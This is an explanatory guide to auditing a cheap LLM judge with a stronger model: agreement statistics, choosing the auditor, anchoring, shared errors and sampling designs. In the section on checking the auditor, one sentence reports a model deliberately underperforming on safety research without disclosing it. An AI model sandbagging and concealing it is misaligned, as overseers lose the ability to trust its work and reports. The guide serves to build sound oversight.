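# Using a stronger AI model to audit and correct a cheaper model's judgments during deployment

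## How the audit works, and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that run chatbots often use one language model to check the work of another. A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in response, as ChatGPT does. The checking model, or judge, reads each of the chatbot's replies and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail. There may be many thousands of replies a day, so companies tend to pick a small, inexpensive judge and accept that some of its verdicts will be wrong.

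An audit is a way to find and reduce those errors while the system is running. The small model, called the cheap judge, judges every reply. A stronger and more expensive model, called the auditor, also judges a sample of those replies. The operator examines the cases where the two models gave different verdicts and rewrites the cheap judge's instructions to address any problems found.

An audit directly measures how often the cheap judge agrees with the auditor, rather than how often it is correct. Because the auditor makes mistakes of its own, a rise in agreement is an improvement only to the extent that the auditor's judgments are correct.

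### Judges, prompts and rubrics

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function that takes one or more samples, together with the context for evaluating them, and returns an evaluation, which may be a label, a score or a ranking. The practitioner's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* argues that the evaluation should be a plain pass or fail, because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale. An item is the thing to be judged, along with everything the judge receives about it. For a chatbot reply, the item might contain the customer's question, the reply and the company's refund policy.

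The prompt is the text that the operator sends to the judge with every item. The same guide includes a complete one, written for a judge of database queries at the software company Honeycomb. That prompt gives the model its role, describes the query language, and sets out guidelines for evaluating queries. It then gives three worked examples, each with a written critique and a verdict of good or bad. It ends with the new query and an instruction to write a critique before the verdict. The rubric is the part of a prompt that states the criteria and how to apply them. In Honeycomb's prompt, the rubric is mainly the guidelines.

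A correction is a change to the cheap judge's prompt in response to disagreements. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, so the operator can make or undo it by editing text. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared an ordinary judging prompt with a stricter one, which required a response to satisfy each criterion explicitly and completely, and a looser one, which accepted equivalent wording. The weaker the model, the more its results changed with the prompt. Editing a cheap judge's prompt can therefore improve its judgments, but it can also easily make them worse.

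Operators use a weak model mostly because of the volume of work. In *Our Own Jev* (2026), a frontier model (one of the most capable available) took about half an hour to judge 1,000 sessions and cost about $6.30, while a small model trained for the same task took under three minutes on one graphics processor. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats frontier-scale judges as impractical in systems where AI agents act quickly, and tests the budget models that AI companies sell for such work, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. *SLMJury* (2026) adds that an operator that relies on an outside company's model must send data off its own network, and that the company may change the model without notice.

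How much accuracy the operator gives up by using a cheaper model is less clear. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges mark answers to trivia questions and found that only the three best, all large models, matched people very closely. Those models are now old, and the more recent *SLMJury* concludes that models with up to 14 billion parameters (weights) can judge reliably, but that no single one does well at every kind of judging. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the studies that gave model judges their credibility do not establish that small ones are as dependable. An operator therefore has to measure a small judge's accuracy on its own items, which is one reason to audit.

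### One cycle, from verdict to new prompt

Suppose a shop's chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day and a cheap judge passes or fails each one. The cheap judge is wrong on 15% of them. The auditor would be wrong on 7% if it judged them all, and both models would be wrong on 5% of all replies. These figures are invented. A real operator would not know them, because calculating them requires a correct verdict for every reply, which the operator doesn't have.

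In one of the day's replies, the chatbot agrees to a customer's request for a refund on shoes bought six weeks ago, although the shop's policy allows refunds only within 30 days. The cheap judge's rubric requires replies to be polite and to settle the customer's request, so the judge passes this one.

The operator then draws a sample of the cheap judge's items for the auditor to re-judge. The sampling rate is the share of items drawn; at 1%, that is 1,000 replies a day. The refund reply is among them. The auditor receives the same input and rubric as the cheap judge but does not see its verdict. If the inputs differed, the verdicts might differ for that reason alone. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a "meta-judge", which instead receives the first judge's evaluation and assesses that.

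The auditor fails the refund reply. An item on which the two verdicts differ is called a disagreement, and someone has to work out its cause. The cheap judge may have misapplied a clear rule, the rubric may not cover the point, or the auditor may be wrong. Here the rubric doesn't mention the shop's policy, so the operator adds a rule to fail any reply that promises something the policy does not allow.

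That line could lead the cheap judge to fail replies that describe a real exception to the 30-day limit. So before releasing the new prompt, the operator runs the old and new versions on a holdout set, a collection of labelled items that nobody has used to write a correction. Each item has a reference label, the verdict that the operator treats as correct when scoring a judge. Reference labels may come from people, from real outcomes (such as the shop refusing the refund) or from the auditor. If they come from the auditor, the test measures only agreement with the auditor.

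If the new prompt does better, it goes live, the auditor gets a fresh sample and the cycle repeats. At Honeycomb, where a human expert did the checking, three rounds of revision brought agreement above 90%. In the guide, the exercise is repeated regularly and whenever something important changes, such as the model behind the product.

The audit happens after the cheap judge has ruled, so the customer with the shoes has already been promised a refund, and the audit can help only with later replies. Some operators also use escalation, which sends an item to the stronger model before any verdict goes out, usually because the cheap judge is unsure.

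### Measuring, noticing change and correcting

Operators run audits for three purposes, and each asks something different of the auditor.

An operator may only want to measure the cheap judge's error. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a monitor in which a cheap judge scores every item and a strong judge, the auditor, scores a sample that fits the budget. The monitor then uses the sampled scores to adjust the overall average. If the auditor's failure rate on the sample is 3 percentage points higher than the cheap judge's, the operator adds 3 percentage points to the cheap judge's failure rate for the whole day. The individual verdicts and the prompt stay the same. The adjusted figure estimates what the auditor would have found on all 100,000 replies, so any bias in the auditor's judgments also affects the estimate.

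Detecting change is easier in one respect, because an auditor that is slightly too lenient can still show that quality is falling, provided its leniency stays the same. Thakur and colleagues found something similar when they used judges to rank nine models. Mistral 7B, a small model, often disagreed with people on individual answers but ranked the nine in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is identical). Constant leniency is hard to guarantee, though, because the items may change (traffic drift) or the auditor may change (auditor drift), for example after a silent update. To detect auditor drift, Li has the strong judge regularly re-score an anchor set, a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items stay the same, a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed.

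To correct the cheap judge, the operator needs the individual disagreements and some account of the reasons for them, not just an average. The auditor's mistakes also do the most damage here, because a wrong verdict can become a rule in the cheap judge's prompt and affect every later item of that kind.

### Counting errors and agreement

To see how the usual measures work, suppose further that 20,000 of the day's 100,000 replies deserve to fail. The cheap judge's 15,000 errors might then fall like this:

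| | Should pass | Should fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap judge passes | 74,000 | 9,000 | 83,000 |
| Cheap judge fails | 6,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, here 74,000 plus 11,000 out of 100,000, or 85%. The 9,000 bad replies that the judge passed are false passes, and the 6,000 good replies that it failed are false fails. Accuracy combines these two kinds of error, so it doesn't show that this judge catches only 55% of the bad replies (its recall) or that 65% of the replies it fails are actually bad (its precision). A judge that passed everything would be 80% accurate but catch no bad replies. For this reason, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* warns against raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other, and recommends precision and recall.

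Another remedy is to subtract the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both do this with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two measures define chance differently, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random, but at their own pass rate. The cheap judge passes 83% of replies and 80% deserve to pass, so chance agreement is 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20, or about 0.70, and kappa is 0.50. Scott's pi uses the average of the two rates for both raters. Here that is 81.5%, and pi is also 0.50. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0 and a pi of −0.11, because a difference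 between the raters' overall rates also lowers pi.

Neither number carries over reliably from one set of items to another. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17. Their 85% agreement matches the cheap judge's agreement with the correct verdicts, but their kappa is higher, at 0.69. One obstetrician called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. The categories are therefore more evenly filled than in the judge's case, and chance accounts for less of the agreement.

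Correcting for chance matters in practice. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the score people gave it. For judges with a Scott's pi above 0.80, the gap was at most about 5 points.

For judges that give scores instead of verdicts, a common measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score, regardless of which is higher. Scores of 4, 2 and 5 against reference scores of 5, 2 and 3 are off by 1, 0 and 2 points, so the mean absolute error is 1.

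All of these measures compare a judge's verdicts with a set of reference verdicts. If the reference verdicts are the auditor's instead of the correct ones, they measure agreement with the auditor, which is 88% in the running example. That figure counts the 5,000 replies that both models get wrong as agreements, because two wrong verdicts on a pass-or-fail question must match. A cheap judge that copied the auditor perfectly would have 100% agreement but be right 93% of the time.

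### Where the practice came from

Examiners faced the same problem with human markers long before there were AI models to check. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, traces studies of multiple marking back to 1949, when four examiners independently marked the same school essays and a researcher combined their marks. In this form of double marking, both markers' judgments count towards the result. It also needs twice as many markers, which is a serious obstacle in a system that handled around 16 million scripts in the summer of 2012. English exam boards chose to check a sample and to treat the most senior examiner's mark as the closest to the truth, much as an audit treats the stronger model's judgment.

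The senior examiner may not deserve this authority. Benton (2019), in *Which Is Better: One Experienced Marker or Many Inexperienced Markers?*, used scripts that exam boards include in markers' piles to monitor their marking. Across 724 exam papers, the average mark from several junior examiners predicted pupils' results in other exams slightly better than the senior examiner's mark did. The difference in correlation was just under 0.02, so the seniors were hardly poor markers. In Benton's account, though, their authority rested mainly on the practical need for somebody to settle disputes.

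Strong language models began serving as judges in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* described a process much like the audit cycle. Policy experts and GPT-4 separately labelled the same examples, then the experts examined the discrepancies, clarified the written policy, and repeated the process. A much smaller model could then learn from GPT-4's labels and moderate content in large volumes.

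From about 2025, researchers turned to maintaining judges after release. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a continuing problem, because a judge that agrees with people at launch can later agree less as users and cases change, even if the judge itself stays the same. Their system tracks a judge's errors, decides when to revise its prompt and picks the past cases to learn from. One of its methods asks a stronger model for twelve new rubrics, tests them alongside the existing prompt and keeps whichever scores best. The stronger model only proposes the wording, and people supply the scores that the judge has to match.

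## Choosing the auditor and what it is shown

An audit helps only if the auditor judges the specific material better than the cheaper model does. The operator has to test both models on the task before letting one correct the other, because a higher price or a good place on a general leaderboard doesn't establish that the auditor is better at it.

### Checking that the auditor is the better judge

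The test needs a set of real items that people have labelled without seeing either model's verdict. Both models judge every item with the same prompt, and the operator compares their verdicts item by item.

Suppose the shop labels 100 replies and each model's accuracy on them matches its overall accuracy. The cheap judge gets 15 wrong and the auditor gets 7 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. So only the auditor is right on 10 replies, and only the cheap judge is right on 2. The other 88 don't help show which model is more accurate, because both were right or both were wrong.

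McNemar's test, a standard method, uses only the 12 cases where exactly one model was right. If the models were equally good, each case would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. So 100 labels are just enough here. With 50 labels and a split of 5 to 1, that chance would be 22%, and the operator could not rule out luck.

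*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that judges with high overall accuracy can do badly on one narrow kind of item, and that smaller models fall behind larger ones in the same family by more on some items than on others. Only about 20 of the shop's 100 replies deserve to fail, so an auditor could win the overall comparison and still be weak on those. If the shop's main worry is bad replies getting through, it should label extra failing replies and run the comparison on them separately.

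Disagreement among human labellers also limits what the test can show. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how well people agreed with each other before measuring how well models agreed with people. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons between chatbot answers, kappa was 0.92 between people and 0.75 between people and the best model, which leaves room to tell good judges from better ones. On a set of technical-support answers, the figures were only 0.56 and 0.62. An operator whose labellers disagree that much should settle the rubric before using their labels to choose an auditor.

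A judge that gives consistent verdicts is not necessarily a good one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable, with a score of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

Finally, a capable model may do poor work without disclosing it, as OpenAI reported of one of its models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

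### Where stronger models judge better

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges, with the newest dating from spring 2026. On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer in a subject such as mathematics or coding, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers human experts preferred, the same judges all fell between 0.38 and 0.51. Two pairs of models show what an operator might gain by moving up within one company's range:

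| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.75 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Haiku, the cheaper model in its pair, did better on JudgeBench than GPT-5.4, so using GPT-5.4 to audit Haiku on such items might have made Haiku's judgments worse. However, the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and several other models, which may have lowered their scores. Rankings also differed widely between the two tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

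Newer models show a similar contrast. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 against five small models that anyone can download. On RewardBench, a general test of choosing the better of two answers, the large models averaged 92% and the small ones 66%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns the safety of answers, the averages were 71% and 65%.

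Yang and colleagues tested whether each step up in model size or release improved accuracy. They ran four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. They compared each model with the next using McNemar's test, corrected for the number of tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading answers, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it.

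A better prompt can sometimes help as much as a better model. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, gave several models a detailed rubric, asked them to reason step by step, and ran each comparison twice with the answers in opposite order. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, then agreed with people on 71.0% of 400 MT-Bench items. Claude Sonnet 4, which cost about fifteen times as much per judgment, agreed on 69.5% under the same conditions. The gap is too small to show that Flash is better, and a judge's strength makes little difference on MT-Bench anyway. But an operator should still improve the cheaper judge's prompt before comparing it with the auditor, because otherwise the auditor may seem to have an advantage that a better prompt would remove.

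These results suggest that a strong auditor is most useful when the judgment can be right or wrong, such as whether a reply breaks the shop's refund policy. A bigger model is likely to help less in judging whether the reply is friendly enough, because that is closer to a preference.

### Errors the two models share

Even a more accurate auditor will miss some of the cheap judge's errors because it makes the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap in errors across 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers counted only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. They compared each model with similarly capable models from other developers and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more.

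Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern among newer models. They measured the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 among large models from different companies and 0.40 among three large Gemini models, so choosing a model from a different company made almost no difference. But the correlation between a large model and a small downloadable one was only 0.07.

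The shop's two models are both wrong on 5% of replies, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors. If the correlation were 0.07, they would both be wrong on about 1.7%. The lower figure is encouraging for an operator whose cheap judge is a small open model, but the small models in the study were poor judges, and some of their errors may have been little better than guesses. A cheap judge good enough to deploy may share more errors with its auditor. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised decision models, and the correlation remained when the researchers moved to each vendor's higher tier.

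Taking several verdicts on each item and going with the majority may help little if they all come from the same model. When Yang and colleagues tested this, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between a Qwen3 model's repeated verdicts was above 0.94, so the extra votes mostly repeated the first.

The researchers' calculation shows how correlated errors limit the benefit of a jury, which takes a majority vote of one judge's repeated verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, each would have the same chance of being right on every item, equal to the judge's accuracy *p*. The researchers instead drew a new chance for each item from a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1 and *ρ* is the correlation between the verdicts' errors. When *ρ* is near 1, *s* is near 0, and almost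 every chance drawn is close to 0 or 1. The verdicts on an item are then nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so a majority vote changes little. This method predicted the juries' accuracy to within 2 percentage points, while assuming independence typically gave predictions that were off by 8 or 9.

Juries of different models do somewhat better, but less well than their size suggests. Hossain and colleagues use a simple formula for the number of independent judges that a jury of *n* is worth:

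*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average error correlation)

Their ten small judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar calculation by Kohli, in which nine frontier judges from seven model families were worth about two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote could not identify which model was right.

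For an audit, this means that one well-chosen auditor is usually a better purchase than several similar ones.

### Another family or a stronger model

The correlations above suggest that model family, meaning one company's line of models, is a poor guide to which models share errors. The common advice to choose an auditor from a different family has sensible reasoning behind it, but a better approach is to measure how much the two models' errors overlap on the labelled set, where the operator already has both models' verdicts.

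Suppose the shop's current auditor comes from the same model family as the cheap judge, which is wrong on 15 of 100 replies. The auditor is wrong on 7. It catches 10 of the judge's errors and wrongly overrules the judge twice. A rival auditor from another family is wrong on 9 replies but shares only 2 errors with the judge, so it catches the other 13. It also wrongly overrules the judge 7 times. If a person will examine each disagreement before changing the prompt, the rival is attractive because it finds more real errors. If the auditor's verdicts will be used for corrections without review, the more accurate auditor is safer.

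Independence helps little if the added judges are not accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a group of six large ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 91.5%. Three of the large models voting alone reached 93.3%.

It may matter more whether the auditor comes from the same model family as the chatbot whose replies it judges. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

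*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found no such favouritism when three models checked answers for errors. Models caught errors in their own answers about as often as the other two did, and the difference of half a percentage point could easily be chance. But the researchers had planted those errors, and a model may spot a planted mistake yet miss one it would have made itself. An operator with two equally accurate candidates therefore has some reason to prefer the one less closely related to the chatbot, but not to give up much accuracy for it.

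### Whether to show the auditor the first verdict

The shop's audit is blind, meaning the auditor doesn't see the cheap judge's verdict. In a sighted audit, the auditor reads that verdict, usually with the reasons, and decides whether to uphold it. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) used the sighted design on records of tutoring sessions. One model labelled each of the tutor's remarks and gave a short reason. A second model read the remark, the rubric and the first model's reason, then kept or revised the label.

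The main benefit of showing the auditor the cheaper model's judgment is that it can see the reasons. Silva and colleagues argue that a second model can use them to detect flawed reasoning as well as wrong verdicts. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), two models preferred the same piece of creative writing. One gave all the reasons on a human checklist, while the other offered mostly generic remarks and scored 8% against the list. A blind audit would count this as agreement and check no further, although the second model may well misjudge the next item.

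Reviewing a model's labels is also quicker than labelling from scratch, at least for people. In a small trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's labels on 40 passages, then labelled passages without seeing the model's answers. Labelling without the answers took them about 50% longer and slightly lowered agreement.

The danger is anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to drift towards a value seen beforehand. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.7 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage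 points.

The same researchers ran an experiment that closely resembles an audit. A small model, Llama-3-8B, sorted 441 marketing messages into three compliance categories, and GPT-4.1 then re-judged the 222 messages that the small model had got wrong, according to human labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the small model's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. Shared errors were a bigger problem than anchoring in this experiment, because GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label 66% of the time without seeing it, compared with 82% when the label was shown.

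Giving the auditor tools to check the facts doesn't remove the problem. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, let judges run code and query databases to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. They then added a note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after seeing the note. When the two Claude models did so, they had usually investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert.

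The note sometimes helped. It led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to abandon 18% of its correct verdicts, but also to correct 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose those rates applied to the shop's daily sample of 1,000 replies. On 100 of them, the cheap judge is wrong and the auditor would be right if it didn't see the judge's verdict. If it did, it would accept 18 of those errors. On another 20, only the cheap judge is right, and seeing its verdict would lead the auditor to correct 6 mistakes. The auditor would make 12 more mistakes overall, yet the two models would agree on 904 replies instead of 880.

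The real effect would probably be smaller, because Brown and colleagues found that a claim credited to an earlier AI judge had less influence than one credited to an expert. But even a smaller effect could increase the auditor's agreement with the cheaper model without making the judgments more accurate. Anchoring may also be strongest where the audit matters most, since *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports Temkit's finding that earlier conversation turns shift a model's judgments most on items it is unsure about.

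Warning the auditor to ignore the earlier verdict helps only sometimes. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a one-line instruction cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, a warning prevented the loss of accuracy on marketing messages that the small model had originally labelled correctly, but it did not improve scores on a summarising task.

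The case for a blind first verdict is stronger, since the audit is meant to find errors that the cheap judge's answer might conceal. Once the auditor has recorded its verdict, the operator can still show it the cheap judge's reasoning where the two disagree and ask what went wrong. Where they agree, a person or the auditor can read a few of the cheap judge's explanations to check whether the verdict was right for a good reason.

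### The evidence both models need

The choice of auditor may matter less than what the operator shows it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges the same outputs with and without the material those outputs were supposed to respect, such as a source document. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

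In one test, the judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims had support in a document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing them the document raised scores by about 0.2, while the choice of judge changed them by about 0.02.

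One of their cases shows how a judge can miss an error when it sees only the assistant's reply. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. The judge passed this reply all three times, since it looked careful and honest. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one stated a price range per square foot.

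Showing a judge more material can also make it less accurate. On news summaries, providing the original article raised balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, but adding a correct summary written by a person lowered it to 0.618. The judge began to reject accurate sentences, apparently because the human summary didn't mention the same facts. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. So an operator can safely show a judge the correct refund date, but showing it an example of a good reply to an angry customer may lead it to reject other good replies.

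The relevant part of a source can be short. When the judge saw only the sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors but raised slightly more false alarms. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms with little downside. An irrelevant document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, whereas the right document lowered them to 7.5.

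Documents helped much less on dialogue and on summaries of long texts, and only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers tested met the standard they had set in advance. Some of the detailed results, including those on shortened and irrelevant sources, depend on a second model deciding whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. The researchers scored the comparison of the 1,100 claims directly against human labels, so it doesn't depend on that second model.

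Giving both models identical inputs keeps the comparison fair, but if a necessary piece of evidence is missing, neither model can use it. Suppose the shop had left its refund policy out of the item. The cheap judge and the auditor would both have seen a polite reply that settled the customer's request, and both would probably have passed it. The audit would then have recorded an agreement, and raising the sampling rate would not have exposed the mistake.

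An operator can look for such gaps by having the auditor judge a small number of items twice, once with the usual input and once with everything a careful employee would consult, such as the full policy, the order record and the chatbot's own instructions. If the auditor's verdict changes, the operator should check whether the added material justifies the change. If it does, the operator should give both models that material, because a new line in the rubric cannot help a model apply a policy missing from its input.

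## Choosing which judgments to re-check

The auditor can re-judge only a small share of the replies, and the best way to choose them depends on what the operator wants to learn. A single sample is often poorly suited to both estimating how often the two models disagree and finding faults worth correcting. The estimate requires a sample that resembles the whole day's traffic, while finding faults requires as many disagreements as possible, including some of the rare kinds.

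### Uniform random sampling

In a uniform random sample, every reply has the same chance of being audited. The share of disagreements in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole day's replies, meaning it is not systematically too high or too low. The operator doesn't need to know where the cheap judge tends to go wrong, so the sample can also reveal faults that nobody suspected.

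The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the disagreement rate and *n* is the number of audited items. The shop's two models disagree on 12% of replies, so 300 audits give a margin of about 3.7 percentage points, and 1,000 audits give 2.0. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits, and getting it down to 1 point would take about 4,060. The size of the day's traffic hardly matters, provided the sample is a small part of it.

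The margin covers only random variation in which judgments are sampled. On average, 300 audits would produce 36 disagreements, of which 30 are errors by the cheap judge and 6 are errors by the auditor. A larger sample would measure the 12% disagreement rate more precisely, but it would still miss the errors that both models make, so the estimate would not move closer to the cheap judge's true error rate of 15%.

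Uniform sampling is weak at finding rare faults. Suppose the operator worries that the chatbot sometimes reveals another customer's address, and the auditor finds no such case in 300 replies. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* clean audits is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 1% here. The rule approximates the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the rate at which a sample would be clean only 5% of the time. If the chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day, as many as 1,000 such replies could still be getting through each day. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the operator would need about 30,000 clean audits.

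### Splitting the sample by verdict or topic

Stratified sampling divides the replies into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The cheap judge's verdict is an easy way to divide them. Suppose the auditor would overrule 7,500 of the 83,000 replies that the cheap judge passes (9%) and 4,500 of the 17,000 that it fails (26%). If the shop audits 150 replies from each group, it finds about 53 disagreements, compared with about 36 in a simple random sample of 300.

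The raw disagreement rate in that sample is 18%, which is too high because failed replies make up half the sample but only 17% of the traffic. The operator corrects this by multiplying each group's rate by that group's share of traffic and adding the results, which gives 12% again. The margin of error is slightly wider than before, at 4.0 points, because the larger group received fewer audits.

The extra disagreements come from replies that the cheap judge failed, so most involve good replies that it should have passed. A team that worries more about bad replies getting through has to audit passes, even though disagreements are rarer there.

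Sampling replies separately from each topic guarantees some coverage of small but important subjects. If 2% of replies concern refunds, a uniform sample of 300 contains about six of them. Reserving 50 audits for refunds would show much more about what goes wrong there and help the operator track that topic over time. But this approach helps only when somebody has thought of the relevant division, and a rare fault spread across every topic remains just as hard to find.

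An operator that mainly wants a good estimate of accuracy should usually audit each group in proportion to its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. They repeatedly drew 200 answers and compared the estimated accuracy with the true figure of 80.5%. The typical error was 2.5 points when they drew in proportion to group size and 4.6 points when they drew equally from each group, because the equal split used many audits on small groups. An ideal split, based on information no real operator would have, reduced the error only to 2.4 points.

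### Sampling where the cheap judge is unsure

An operator can ask the cheap judge to state its confidence with each verdict, then audit mostly the low-confidence ones. The operator can also ask for the same judgment several times and see how much the answers vary. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses this variation to decide which scores need more repeats.

Suppose the shop's judge has low confidence on 10,000 replies a day, and the auditor would disagree with it on 40% of them. If all 300 audits go to these replies, the shop finds about 120 disagreements, more than three times as many as with uniform sampling. But those 10,000 replies contain only 4,000 of the day's 12,000 disagreements. The sample misses the other 8,000, which are on replies where the judge had high confidence. The 40% rate is also a poor guide to the cheap judge's work as a whole.

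Confident errors are common because models estimate their own reliability poorly. Choi and colleagues found that answers given with more confidence were usually more accurate, but that the stated confidence was often far too high. On a test that combined text and images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 60 points for others.

This matters for corrections because a gap in the rubric may not lower the cheaper judge's confidence. The reply that promised a late refund met every line of the rubric, so the judge had no basis for low confidence. An operator that audits only low-confidence verdicts could miss the faults that are easiest to fix by adding a line to the rubric.

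### Sampling new kinds of item

Another approach is to prioritise the replies least similar to those already audited. Software can convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure its distance from the nearest audited reply.

Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards, and the chatbot sends 200 replies a day about them. A uniform sample of 300 would contain none of these replies on about 55% of days, whereas a sample weighted toward novelty would include some right away. But the weighted sample would include fewer familiar replies, where the cheap judge may still be making most of its errors. It would also include oddities, such as garbled messages, that may never matter again. The resulting error estimate could be too high or too low, depending on whether the unusual replies are harder or easier to judge than the rest.

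### Weighting the results

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias from unequal sampling. Each audited item counts for as many items as it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. If *N* is the number of replies and *π* is an audited reply's chance of selection, then

estimated disagreement rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of 1 ÷ *π* over the disagreements found

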